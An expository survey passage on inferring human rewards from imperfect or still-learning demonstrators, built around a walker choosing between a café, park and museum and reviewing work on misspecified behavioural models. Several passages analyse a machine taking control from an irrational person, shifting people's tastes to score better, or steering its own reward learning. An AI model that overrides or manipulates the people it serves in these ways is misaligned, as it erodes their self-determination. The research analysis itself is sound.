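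Two papers make more modest assumptions by varying beta. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot asks for extra demonstrations focused on particular features, then assumes a high beta for those features and a low one for the rest. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts beta for each response that a person judges. Earlier methods set it for a whole scenario, and so gave less weight even to unbiased judgements. Both approaches need far less data than learning a planner from scratch, but they rely on the designer to specify when a person is likely to judge well.

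### Preference relative to what counts as a mistake

Whether someone appears biased can depend on the planner the observer assumes. When people repeatedly choose between two options with uncertain payoffs, they often seem to learn more from results that confirm their choices. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) shows that this pattern also appears in data from a simulated, unbiased agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The agent learns less from each new result as evidence accumulates, which looks like bias when the fitted model assumes a constant learning rate.

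Similarly, the walker's preferences are defined only relative to a normative assumption about which of her actions are mistakes. If none of them are, going to the café every day shows that she prefers it to the park. If failing to think ahead is a mistake, the same visits show only that she gets more from entering the café than from entering the other places, and she may well prefer the park. If she is following a fixed rule, the visits show no preference at all. Watching her for more afternoons cannot settle which description is right, but her own view of her choices can if the observer is willing to trust it.

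The assumption also affects who gets to decide. With the usual rewards, a machine that treats her short-sightedness as a mistake calculates a gain of 0.8 each time it takes her to the park instead. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine serving an irrational person's inferred reward would do best by taking control from her. They add that their framework does not yet capture self-determination, so it cannot distinguish helping her from overriding her.

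## When the demonstrator does not know the reward

Suppose the walker has just moved to town. She has tried the café and the museum but not the park, which she assumes is dull, and she goes to the café every afternoon. An observer who assumes she knows the rewards ranks the café first, and a machine that acts on this ranking keeps sending her there, with a regret of 0.8. Watching her for longer makes the observer more confident but no more accurate, because she never visits the park and so never learns that she is wrong about it.

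In 1998 Russell asked whether a reward function could be inferred by watching an agent while it learns, and not only afterwards. Most later work avoided this question by assuming that the agent had finished learning. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) return to it in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*.

### Two kinds of learner

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the demonstrator the learner. The observer, whom they call the predictor, does not see the learner's rewards and must estimate them, or the action values Q if there are several states. In the simplest version there is one state, so each outing counts as a single action whose reward is the outing's return.

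They consider two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner may choose badly at first, but her total regret over T steps grows more slowly than T, so her average loss per step shrinks to zero. A Boltzmann learner applies the Boltzmann rule, with a fixed beta, to her current estimates of the rewards. Her estimates approach the true rewards, and the sum of her largest errors stays below some function f(T) that grows more slowly than T, such as √T. The newcomer loses 0.8 every afternoon and never learns what the park is worth, so she fits neither description and the guarantees below do not cover her.

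The predictor's error can be measured in three ways, each summed over all steps:

- The best-response distance is the true reward lost by someone who always takes the best action according to the predictor's latest estimate.
- The KL divergence measures how far the Boltzmann choice probabilities under the estimated rewards differ from those under the true rewards.
- The largest error is the biggest difference between the estimated and true reward of any action.

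The predictor succeeds if the total grows more slowly than T. The results are the same for one state and for many.

| Measure of error | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| Best-response distance | Possible | Open |
| KL divergence | Impossible | Open |
| Largest error | Impossible | Possible |

The open cases are partly settled. If every estimated reward is within e of the true one, acting on the estimates loses at most 2e in reward per step, and the KL divergence is at most 2 × beta × e. So with one state, once the learner has tried every action, success on the largest error implies success on the other two measures. A sharper bound, proportional to beta × √(number of actions × T), remains unproved. It would not get worse when the demonstrator takes some actions very rarely.

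### Why a good learner can hide the rest of her ranking

When the demonstrator is a no-regret learner, the predictor can assign a reward of 1 to her latest action and 0 to all others. Someone who always chooses the action with the highest estimated reward then repeats her choices one step late. If the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, his total loss exceeds hers by at most 1.

Her visits may never reveal the rest of her ranking. Suppose she happens to pick the park on her first afternoon and goes back every afternoon. She has no regret if the returns of the café, museum and park are 1, 0.5 and 1.8, and none if they are 0.5, 1 and 1.8. Her visits are the same in both cases, so the predictor makes the same estimates. The café's two possible returns are 0.5 apart, so the errors in its estimated return in the two cases add up to at least 0.5 every afternoon. In at least one case, the total error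 over T afternoons is therefore at least 0.25 × T, which does not grow more slowly than T.

This learner would have done badly if another place had been best, but the result does not depend on her luck. Guo and colleagues describe a learner who picks at random for about T^(2/3) steps and then commits to the option with the best average. Over 1,000 afternoons, she would spend 100 on random outings and 900 at the place she liked most. Her average regret shrinks to zero as the number of afternoons grows, whatever the rewards are. But her random outings do not depend on the rewards, and her final choice shows only which place had the best average.

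### The averaging estimator

A Boltzmann learner keeps going to inferior places even after she knows better, and this makes her full ranking visible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimate it from the share of past steps on which she took each action:

estimated reward of a = (1/beta) × [log share(a) − average over a' of log share(a')] + m.

As before, the observer has to fix the average reward, m, by convention. With beta at 1 and m at 1.1, the observer can recover the walker's three returns, apart from rounding, from her long-run shares of 26, 16 and 58 percent.

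The shares also include choices she made before she knew her tastes. Suppose she takes 50 afternoons to notice that the park refreshes her, and treats its return as 0 until then. After 100 afternoons, the park's estimated lead over the café is 0. It rises to about 0.64 after 500 afternoons and 0.78 after 5,000, close to the true 0.8.

Once she has tried every action, the largest error at step t is, with probability at least 1 − epsilon, no more than

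(2 / (beta × kappa)) × √(2 log(2k(T − 1) / epsilon) / (t − 1)) + f(t − 1) / (kappa × (t − 1)).

Here k is the number of actions, and kappa is the smallest share or true choice probability of any action. The first term covers chance variation in her choices, and the second covers her errors about the rewards. If f grows like √t, both terms shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√t.

The bound is loose. After 1,000 afternoons, at 95 percent confidence, the first term alone is still about 1.9. That exceeds the whole range of returns, although the typical sampling error would be about 0.1. The bound is also looser for someone who chooses well. With beta at 5, she goes to the museum about once in 680 afternoons, and the first term is about 21 times larger.

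### Changes in behaviour as evidence

An observer who knows how the learner explores can recover more about the reward. Guo and colleagues study multi-armed bandits, which are repeated choices among options with random rewards. One standard algorithm tries all remaining options in turn and drops an option when its average reward falls too far below the best average. The largest gap it allows is 2√(2 log T / n), where T is the total number of rounds and n is the number of times each remaining option has been tried. The observer can therefore estimate roughly how much worse an option is than the best one from when the learner drops it.

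Suppose the walker follows this rule for 1,000 afternoons, with returns that vary from day to day and are halved to fit the algorithm's scale from 0 to 1. She drops the museum after about 131 visits and the café after about 345. Putting these numbers into the formula and doubling the results gives the correct gaps, with the museum 1.3 behind the park and the café 0.8 behind it. An observer who did not know the constant in the rule could still work out that the museum is about 1.6 times as far behind the park as the café is.

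Guo and colleagues also prove that no method can reduce the error in estimating an option's reward much below 1/√n, where n is the number of times the learner tried that option. A learner who quickly gives up on bad options earns more reward but tries those options fewer times, so an observer can't estimate their rewards as accurately.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that a learner's choices can reveal more about her preferences than the choices of someone who has finished learning. In one example, two actions each lead to an apple or a banana with equal probability. Someone who knows this has no reason to favour either action, so her choices don't reveal which fruit she prefers. A learner who thinks the action caused the result tends to repeat it after getting the fruit she likes, which reveals her preference.

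The same effect can expose potential shaping, which an experienced demonstrator's choices cannot reveal. Giles and Chan simulated a learner whose true reward was one of four rewards that differed only by shaping. With beta at 5, the observer became almost certain of the true reward within 500 demonstrations.

The outing example shows how this can happen. Suppose the walker values each step at its own reward plus her current estimate of what follows, and all her estimates start at zero. If she enjoys the park on entering it, she begins to favour it after one visit. If the pleasure comes when she gets home, she learns from her first visit only that going home from the park is pleasant. She needs a second visit before she begins to favour setting off for the park.

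These gains depend on modelling the demonstrator's learning. In 150 simulated runs on a small grid with 25 possible reward functions, Giles and Chan had the observer mistake a learner for an experienced demonstrator, or the reverse. After 181 demonstrations, the probability the observer gave the true reward function was barely above its initial 4 percent. Assuming the right type of learner but the wrong parameter did much less harm. For a learner in the middle of the parameter range, the true function still reached at least 20 percent for most of the values the observer could assume.

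Other methods also rely on a known learning rule. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) infers the reward from successive changes in the learner's policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) needs only states and actions, but assumes that the observer knows how fast the learner updates. Nobody knows in much detail what learning rule a real person follows or how fast that person updates.

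### Helping someone who is still learning

A machine that can act does not have to wait for a person to try an unfamiliar option. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a setting where a person suggests an option in each round and a robot decides which option to take. The person sees the resulting reward, while the robot sees only her suggestions.

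A robot that always follows the newcomer's most frequent suggestion works well if she knows her tastes. If she is still learning them, the two may never find out about the park, because she suggests the café as the best place she knows and the robot takes her there. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can avoid this if she most often suggests the option with the best average so far. The robot tries every option occasionally, but less often over time, and otherwise follows her most frequent suggestion. One trip to the park would be enough, since the newcomer would suggest it from then on.

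They also trained robots by reinforcement learning to help simulated people choose among four options over 50 rounds. Each option gave a reward of 1 with an unknown probability and otherwise 0. The table shows the change in total reward when the robot helped.

| How the person chose | Robot had the right model | Robot assumed she knew the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
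| Repeated an option that paid, otherwise switched | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option with the probability that it was best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Highest optimistic estimate, with noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, a robot that assumed the person knew the rewards was worse than no robot. The near-optimal person lost a little reward even when the robot had the right model, because the robot's training was imperfect.

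The person who switched whenever an option failed to pay never settled on the best option when she was alone. With the robot's help, her regret fell to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy. The robot could tell from each suggestion whether the last option had paid, so it could do the learning for her. Across 12 strategies, people whose early choices revealed more about the best option had lower regret with help (correlation −0.82). So the newcomer would get better help from a machine if she reacted visibly to each outing than if she politely kept suggesting the café.

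### Preferences that people discover or construct

All these methods assume that the demonstrator is discovering a fixed reward function. Under this assumption, her preference is what she would choose after learning, so the newcomer already prefers the park, although she has never been there. People often talk this way, as when a friend says the newcomer would love the park.

Other methods, including cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, assume that the person already knows her reward. Suppose a machine asks the newcomer what she wants from her afternoons. She says coffee and confirms that she is sure. If the machine assumes that she knows her reward, it has no reason to ask anything else. The assumption does little harm in familiar situations, but it could be disastrous if a powerful machine pursued her answer to an extreme.

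Her answer may instead be a simplification based on the few situations she knows. If so, the machine has reason to describe other situations to her, such as a café with excellent coffee where nobody ever speaks to her. On this view, she has many partial preferences, and a complete reward function exists only once someone has combined them. Different ways of combining them could produce different reward functions.

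Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) point out in *Beyond expert users* that people often know too little about a product to have a preference about its features. Someone buying her first camera cannot say which sensor she wants until she learns what a sensor does. The researchers tested five leading AI models as shopping assistants for such users, whom they simulated. None exceeded 56 percent accuracy after five turns of conversation. The assistants could find suitable items but did too little to teach users what they needed to know. This result is consistent with either view, because the buyer could be discovering a preference she already had or forming a new one.

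Some evidence is harder to explain as people discovering preferences they already had. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preferences had been weak or uncertain. People also favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. Kanwal and Tran conclude that measuring a preference can change it. An observer who asks the newcomer to choose between the café and the museum may therefore strengthen whichever preference she expresses.

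One way to tell the two views apart is to check whether the order of her experiences affects her final ranking. If she would reach the same ranking whichever place she tried first, there is a single ranking to discover. If a year of visiting museums would make her prefer museums, but a year of visiting parks would make her prefer parks, then what she would choose "after learning" depends on which experiences she is given.

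### When the machine can change the reward

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to cover reward functions that change. In their model, a person has a different reward function in each state of mind, and a machine's actions can change her state of mind. An outing, for example, can then have several values, and the designer must decide which of them count.

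Suppose ten trips to the museum would turn the newcomer into an enthusiast and raise the museum's return from 0.5 to 3. Left alone, she would go to the café every afternoon. A machine plans her next 100 afternoons, without discounting. The table shows the machine's best plan under four of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare.

| Tastes that count | Best plan | Why |
|---|---|---|
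| Those she has now | Always the park | The park is worth 180, the museum 50 |
| Those she has on each afternoon | Always the museum | The museum is worth 275, the park 180 |
| Those she has at the end | Always the museum | The museum is worth 300, the park 180 |
| Every set of tastes she could have | The park, with at most 61 museum trips | No set of tastes may rate the plan below the café |

If each afternoon is judged by her tastes at the time, the change is worthwhile for any plan of at least 21 afternoons. Carroll and colleagues argue that training recommender systems on clicks comes closest to this objective, and that training chatbots on people's judgements of finished answers comes closest to using final tastes. Both can reward a system for changing what people want.

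Counting only present tastes avoids that incentive here, but not always. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A machine that serves his present ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one. Counting only present tastes can also lock a person into them, because the machine keeps serving them after she has had good reason to change her mind.

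The last objective in the table accepts a plan only if it scores at least as high as leaving her alone under every set of tastes. It then excludes any plan if another scores higher under one set of tastes and no lower under the rest. Carroll and colleagues worry mainly that this is too cautious. If she already went to the park every day, the machine could not take her to the museum even once. In the example it is arguably too permissive, because the park is so much better than the café that a plan can include trips that change her tastes and still score at least as high as leaving her alone.

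Whether the change is bad depends on facts that are not included in the returns. Most people would be glad if a friend taught them to love museums, but the returns would be the same if the friend had taught them to love gambling. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone may not determine which objective is right.

One could object that a single reward function would be enough if the state included her state of mind. Carroll and colleagues answer that this either amounts to using whatever tastes she has each afternoon or leaves open which tastes to use. One could also object that her real tastes never change, only her beliefs, moods and appetite. They agree that someone who refuses a second breakfast need not have changed her tastes. But they doubt that any method could remove all the effects of belief, mood and appetite, or that removing them would leave one true reward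 function.

A designer could also try to prevent the machine from influencing what it learns. For example, a machine that finds cafés easier to arrange might ask the newcomer about her plans only when it rains. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) shows that a machine with this influence may accept an outcome that is worse under every possible reward function in order to steer its learning. The paper's stricter remedy is to make the learned reward depend only on facts that the machine cannot affect. If the rule is "ask her", the designer has to define in advance what counts as asking, which is difficult. The remedy also assumes that there is a fact to learn, and on the constructed view, there is not.

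Carroll and colleagues are nevertheless cautiously optimistic, because people with no theory of which tastes should count still manage to help friends whose tastes change. Taking the newcomer to the park once is easy to justify, since both her present tastes and the enthusiast's rate the park above the café. The ten museum trips are harder, because she would approve of them only afterwards.

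## Inferred rewards that fail because the demonstrator was misread

An observer can have unlimited data, fit it perfectly and still infer a suboptimal reward if the behavioural model is wrong. Let g be the rule that really turns the demonstrator's reward function into a policy, and let f be the rule that the observer assumes. If her true reward function is R, the observer sees the policy g(R) and looks for a reward function R' such that

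f(R') = g(R).

When f and g are the same, R' differs from R only in ways that no one could detect from her behaviour. When they differ, which researchers call misspecification, R' also compensates for the difference, so the observer mistakes part of how she chooses for part of what she wants.

### Which errors a model tolerates

A wrong beta does the least harm. If the walker is Boltzmann-rational with a beta of 1, and the logarithms of her visit ratios are 0.8 for the park against the café and 0.5 for the café against the museum, those are also the true differences in reward. An observer who assumes a beta of 2 divides both by 2 and infers that the park's reward exceeds the café's by 0.4 and the café's exceeds the museum's by 0.25. Every difference is half its true size, but the policy ordering is right, and a machine that uses the inferred reward still sends her to the park. *Inferring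 Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same rescaling for demonstrators who follow the maximum causal entropy model.

The error matters when the machine weighs her enjoyment against something measured on another scale. If the bus fare to the park costs her 0.6, the park is still 0.2 better than the café, but the machine calculates that it is 0.2 worse and sends her to the café.

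Skalse and Abate work out exactly which errors each standard model tolerates. They assume that the observer's model could have produced the behaviour, since otherwise the observer would notice the mismatch. The table covers only cases where the dynamics and the discount are also correct.

| Observer's model | Errors that preserve the policy ordering | Errors that preserve the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
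| Boltzmann-rational | A wrong beta | Any, if she sometimes takes every action and the best actions are the likeliest |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong alpha | A wrong alpha, and some others with no simple description |
| Optimal | None | None |

The true beta or alpha can depend on the reward function in any way. For example, a person may take more care because more is at stake. But it must be the same for all her choices under a given reward function. With any other error, the observer gets the ordering wrong for at least some rewards.

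The optimal model assumes the demonstrator's actions are the best ones, so it doesn't allow for any departure from optimal behaviour. If she follows some other rule and her behaviour happens to be optimal for a reward other than her own, the observer infers that reward.

The Boltzmann model is much safer for an observer who needs only the optimal policies. The walker described earlier picks the best outing on 90 percent of afternoons and a random one otherwise. An observer who assumes a beta of 1 infers that the café and the museum have equal rewards, and that the park's reward is higher by log(93.3 / 3.3), or about 3.3. The tie is wrong and the park's lead is four times too large, but the observer still correctly ranks the park first.

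An observer can infer the wrong reward even when the demonstrator follows one standard model and the observer assumes another. Suppose there are three ways home from the café, each with a reward of 0, and the walker follows the maximum causal entropy model with alpha at 1. The extra options raise the café's soft value to 1 + 0.9 × log 3, or about 1.99, so she goes there more often than to the park. An observer who assumes she is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the café is best, and the regret is 0.8. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier paper by Skalse and Abate, ranks the Boltzmann model as the most robust of the three standard models and the optimal model as the least.

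### Impatience mistaken for a dislike of the park

All three models fail when the observer assumes the wrong discount factor. Suppose the walker is optimal but has a gamma of 0.4. The park is then worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to her, so she goes to the café, which is worth 1. The observer knows every reward except h, the reward for coming home from the park, and assumes a gamma of 0.9. The observer infers from her choice that 0.9h is at most 1, so h is at most 1.11, when it is really 2. Someone with the same rewards but a gamma of 0.9 who relies on this estimate goes to the café and loses 0.8.

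Skalse and Abate prove that when actions affect what happens next, any error in gamma, however small, rules out a guarantee that the inferred reward is within a STARC distance of 0.5 of the true one, on a scale where opposite rewards are 1 apart. The same holds for any error in the dynamics. A small error in gamma can change which plan is better when large positive and negative rewards nearly cancel. Suppose that entering the park gives a reward of -178 and coming home gives 200. With a gamma of 0.89, the park's return is 0 and the café is better. With a gamma of 0.9, the park's return is 2 and the park is better. In the ordinary outing, the same change in gamma only moves the park's return from 1.78 to 1.8. The theorem is therefore more relevant to long plans with high stakes than to ordinary outings. It still matters in practice because, as Skalse and Abate note, researchers often choose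 the discount somewhat arbitrarily, and it is hard to establish afterwards which one a demonstrator used.

Inferring the discount along with the reward can keep an algorithm from misreading delay as indifference. *Model mis-specification and inverse reinforcement learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last possible day. A rational person would do it at once or never. After six days, an algorithm that modeled her as optimal apart from random noise gave a very high probability that the result was worth less to her than the effort. When she finally did the work, her earlier delay was attributed to noise, and the estimate returned roughly to where it had started. A second algorithm, which allowed for the possibility that she gave too much weight to the present, never gave a high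 probability that she did not care.

The impatient walker herself is worse off only if her impatience is an error rather than a preference, in which case she loses 0.8 every afternoon and the machine perpetuates the loss. If it is a preference, the café is right for her, and a machine that took her to the park would leave her 0.2 worse off. The false estimate of h then harms only other people who rely on it.

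Her plans offer some evidence. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of research in which people discount hyperbolically, for example by dividing a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd. With k at 1.5, a reward one step away counts 0.4 times as much as an immediate one, so a walker who discounts this way also picks the café on the day. But seven steps in advance, the café is worth 1 / 11.5 = 0.09 to her and the park 2 / 13 = 0.15, so she plans to go to the park and later changes her mind. Someone with a constant gamma of 0.4 would choose the café however far ahead she planned. The reversal shows that her choices conflict, but an observer still has to decide whether the plan or the choice on the day expresses what she wants.

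Sometimes even behaviour observed across many situations would not show what a person values. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment were available. The theory that he values smoking accurately predicts his behaviour across many imagined situations, yet most people who know about addiction would hesitate to accept it. One proposal they discuss is to give more weight to choices that people make after reflection, advice or a trial period. This is a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer needs assumptions of this kind to infer a person's values from behaviour.

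### Worst cases and typical cases

The theorems in the table concern kinds of error rather than their size. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward, even when the model predicts behaviour almost perfectly. They prove that for any continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann and entropy models, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can sometimes turn the inferred reward into nearly the opposite of the true one.

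This result depends on people being almost indifferent between their options. If we multiply all the walker's rewards by 0.001, she goes to each place on almost exactly a third of her afternoons, and a shift of less than a tenth of a percentage point can reverse the inferred order. But choosing the worst outing instead of the best then reduces her reward by only 0.0013, which is tiny even though it is a large share of what is at stake. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such rewards are unlikely and suggest excluding rewards below a minimum size.

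Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, examined both the worst case and more typical ones. They measured the error in the behavioural model by the KL divergence between the assumed and true action probabilities, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between its inferred and true parameters. In the worst case, with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small divergence can produce a squared error more than half the maximum possible. Their construction alters the demonstrator's probabilities only in tiny intervals around the actions in the data, which no ordinary bias would do.

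Their positive result requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be a strongly concave function of the reward parameters. Roughly, as a parameter rises, an action that has started to become less likely cannot become more likely again. For instance, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward of chocolate never makes her switch to vanilla. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence,

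where c measures how sharply the logarithm curves. An improvement in the model therefore lowers the limit on the error in proportion.

The bound can be very loose. Suppose the impatient walker is Boltzmann-rational with a beta of 1, and the observer knows that h lies between 0 and 3. The observer estimates from her choices that h is 0.89, which gives a squared error of 1.2. The average divergence is only 0.12, but c is so small that the bound on the squared error is 9.9, more than the range of h allows. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem in which the concavity condition fails.

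Their experiments were more encouraging than the bound. In three grid worlds, the demonstrator either underestimated how often her moves would go astray or gave too little weight to the future. In a game of landing a spacecraft, the demonstrator misjudged the engines or was still learning. In every case, the error in the inferred reward rose gradually as the assumed model diverged further from the demonstrator. The researchers then recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the assumed model from near-optimal play towards the imitation policy, it steadily became better at estimating the landing pad's location.

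Each experiment had a single unknown number, such as the position of the pad, which the researchers assumed the data would identify. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function. The difference between the two sets of conclusions suggests that knowing the form of the reward protects an observer against many modelling errors, though not if the assumed form is wrong.

In other simulations, the choice of model mattered more. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, created biased demonstrators by altering the equation that computes the value of each action. Some overestimated their control over chance events, some were optimistic or pessimistic, some gave extra weight to losses, and some were short-sighted. The main tests used 20 random environments with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. An observer who treated a biased demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational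 could do worse than one who ignored the data and kept the initial probabilities. An observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann-rationality. Even mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness.

A bias that the observer models correctly can also make behaviour more informative. Suppose the observer knows that h is between 2 and 3. A patient, optimal walker goes to the park for any h in that range, so the observer learns nothing more from her choice. A walker with a gamma of 0.4 goes there only if h is above 2.5, so her choice halves the range. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, Chan and colleagues found that watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead gave an information gain of 0.004, compared with 0.696 for a driver who planned only three steps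 ahead. A gain of 1.39 would have identified the reward. The short-sighted driver's behaviour was more informative because that driver sometimes left the road to overtake, depending on how much speed mattered.

These findings favour richer behavioural models, which researchers are still developing. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), for example, includes attention in its model of how people plan. But the observer has to find out which bias a person has. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) points out that work on imperfect demonstrators often assumes more data will solve the problem, and asks whether a bias can be identified from behaviour at all. Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so an experimenter could not check the inferred one against it.

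### Options and facts that the observer gets wrong

An observer can understand how someone chooses and still be wrong about which options she considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet concludes that she likes flashy wrapping and high prices.

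The researchers simulated a person who demonstrated the best route available to her, and a robot that inferred her reward from that route and the routes it assumed she could take. The routes crossed four grids with lava, and the robot did not know how much she disliked lava or delay. The table gives the robot's mean regret over 24 cases of each kind, relative to a robot that knew her real options. A negative number means that the robot's wrong assumption happened to help.

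| Robot's error about her options | Was the best route open to her? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Left some out | Yes | 0.04 |
| Added some | Yes | −0.04 |
| Left some out and added others | Yes | −0.001 |
| Added some | No | 0.228 |
| Left some out and added others | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was 0 in every row, but one case in the last row reached 24.7. In that row, the person's choice can be the worst of the options the robot assumes she had. Suppose the museum is the walker's least favourite outing, but she chooses it over staying at home, which has a return of 0, because the café and the park are closed. An observer who thinks she chose among all three outings infers that the museum is her favourite. Acting on that inference once all three are open gives a regret of 1.3.

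Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot should assume too many options rather than too few. If the assumed set includes everything the person could have done, it also includes the options she rejected, so her choice is unlikely to look like the worst. This reduces the danger but does not remove it. In another of their tests, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed that she had also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The regret was still 0.666, even though the robot's set included all her real options. They also suggest that the robot should check with the person when a choice looks odd.

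The observer may also leave out facts that affected the choice, such as the walker's belief about the locked gate, or the weather. Suppose again that coming home from the park is worth 4 on sunny afternoons and 0 on rainy ones, and half of all afternoons are sunny. The walker goes to the park when she sees that it is sunny and to the café when it rains, and gets 2.3 on average. A model that assumes she chooses optimally but omits the weather fits her behaviour by assigning the two places equal value. A machine that breaks this tie by always choosing the café gives her only 1. Adding the weather to the record will help, but collecting more data without it will not.

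An observer may also misread a person's motives because the record is short or incomplete. Many internet services have brief records of many people, but few have long records of any one person. Even a long record may cover only what someone does online. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a student whose record includes her reading of course notes but not the exam or the internship it leads to. An observer might conclude that she reads the notes for pleasure.

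Better prediction does not reliably correct such mistakes. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 percent of her days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict every day correctly, but small errors elsewhere in the model could bring it below 99 percent, and an algorithm that selects for accuracy would then choose the model without the goal. The mistake becomes obvious only when a shortcut to the goal appears and she takes it. Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions that depend most on the reward, such as what she does on day 100, and focusing on their accuracy.

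### Means mistaken for ends

Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and want to stay healthy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) use this example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* to explain how an algorithm can confuse the reward of a state with its value, which includes the later rewards that the state leads to.

People are easily misread when they compare short clips of behaviour. The usual model is that they compare the sums of the rewards inside the clips. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample with two clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. In the other, it scrapes the wall and escapes. The first clip contains more reward, but most people would prefer the second because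 they can see that the car in the first is about to crash.

Suppose a judge compares clips of the walker entering the café and entering the park. The judge includes the rewards she expects after each clip, so she values the clips at 1 and 1.8. An algorithm that assumes she counts only what is in each clip infers a reward of 1.8 for entering the park, where the true reward is 0. Suppose the walker can also stay in the park for another step, with a true reward of 0. The judge values a clip of this at 1.8 too, because she expects the walker to go home afterwards. The inferred reward for going home is 2, which is correct. Under the inferred rewards, entering the park and then going home has a return of 1.8 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.6, while staying in the park for ever has a return of 1.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 18. The machine therefore keeps the walker in the park, so her true return is 0 and the regret is 1.8.

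Unlike potential shaping, this can do harm, because shaping subtracts the potential again when she leaves a state. With a potential of 2 in the park, shaping would add 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 for each extra step there, so the machine would not be rewarded for keeping her there.

Marklund and colleagues prove that even slight confusion can be disastrous. In their example, an agent waits in a common state with a reward of 0, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward M, and returns to the common state. Suppose M is 100 and the agent takes 100 steps on average to leave the common state. The loop then gives an average reward of about 0.97 per step. If the inferred reward for the intermediate state is 5 instead of −1, the loop appears to give about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state appears to give 5. The agent therefore stays there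 and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

More generally, they consider inferred rewards that are a weighted average of the true reward and the value. However small the weight on the value, the agent ends up with the worst policy if M is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. They also show that when people who think ahead compare single steps, the usual algorithm recovers the value plus a constant. When they compare longer clips, it recovers a mixture of reward and value. The theorem covers only this small environment, but they expect similar failures wherever rewarding states are hard to revisit and useful but unrewarding ones are easy to stay in.

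Knox and colleagues propose that the algorithm should model judgements by regret. When actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a clip is

value of its first state − (sum of its rewards + value of its last state).

The clip of the walker entering the park then has a regret of 0 and the clip of her entering the café a regret of 0.8, so the algorithm can explain the judge's choice without giving the park itself any reward. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons made this way identify a reward function with the right optimal policies, and that the usual model lacks this guarantee in several settings. When they collected people's preferences about a grid world, the regret model predicted choices better and led to better policies. The regret model assumes that judges can recognise good decisions, which is less likely when they know little about the task. If a judge wrongly expects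 the walker to come home exhausted, the model attributes that expectation to her tastes.

### Demonstrators with a known margin of error

All these remedies require the observer to describe how a person falls short of the best behaviour. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) require only a limit on how far each demonstrator's return falls below the best possible. They find every reward function that satisfies this limit for each demonstrator, then keep those common to all the demonstrators.

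An observer who judges the impatient walker by a gamma of 0.9 and assumes she is optimal concludes that h is at most 1.11. If the observer instead allows her a shortfall of up to 0.8, her visits to the café imply only that 0.9h is at most 1.8, so h is at most 2, which is a weaker conclusion but a true one. Suppose the observer also watches a friend with the same tastes, who goes to the park and falls short by at most 0.2. Then 0.9h is at least 0.8, so h lies between 0.89 and 2. A machine that used the middle of this range, about 1.44, would choose the park.

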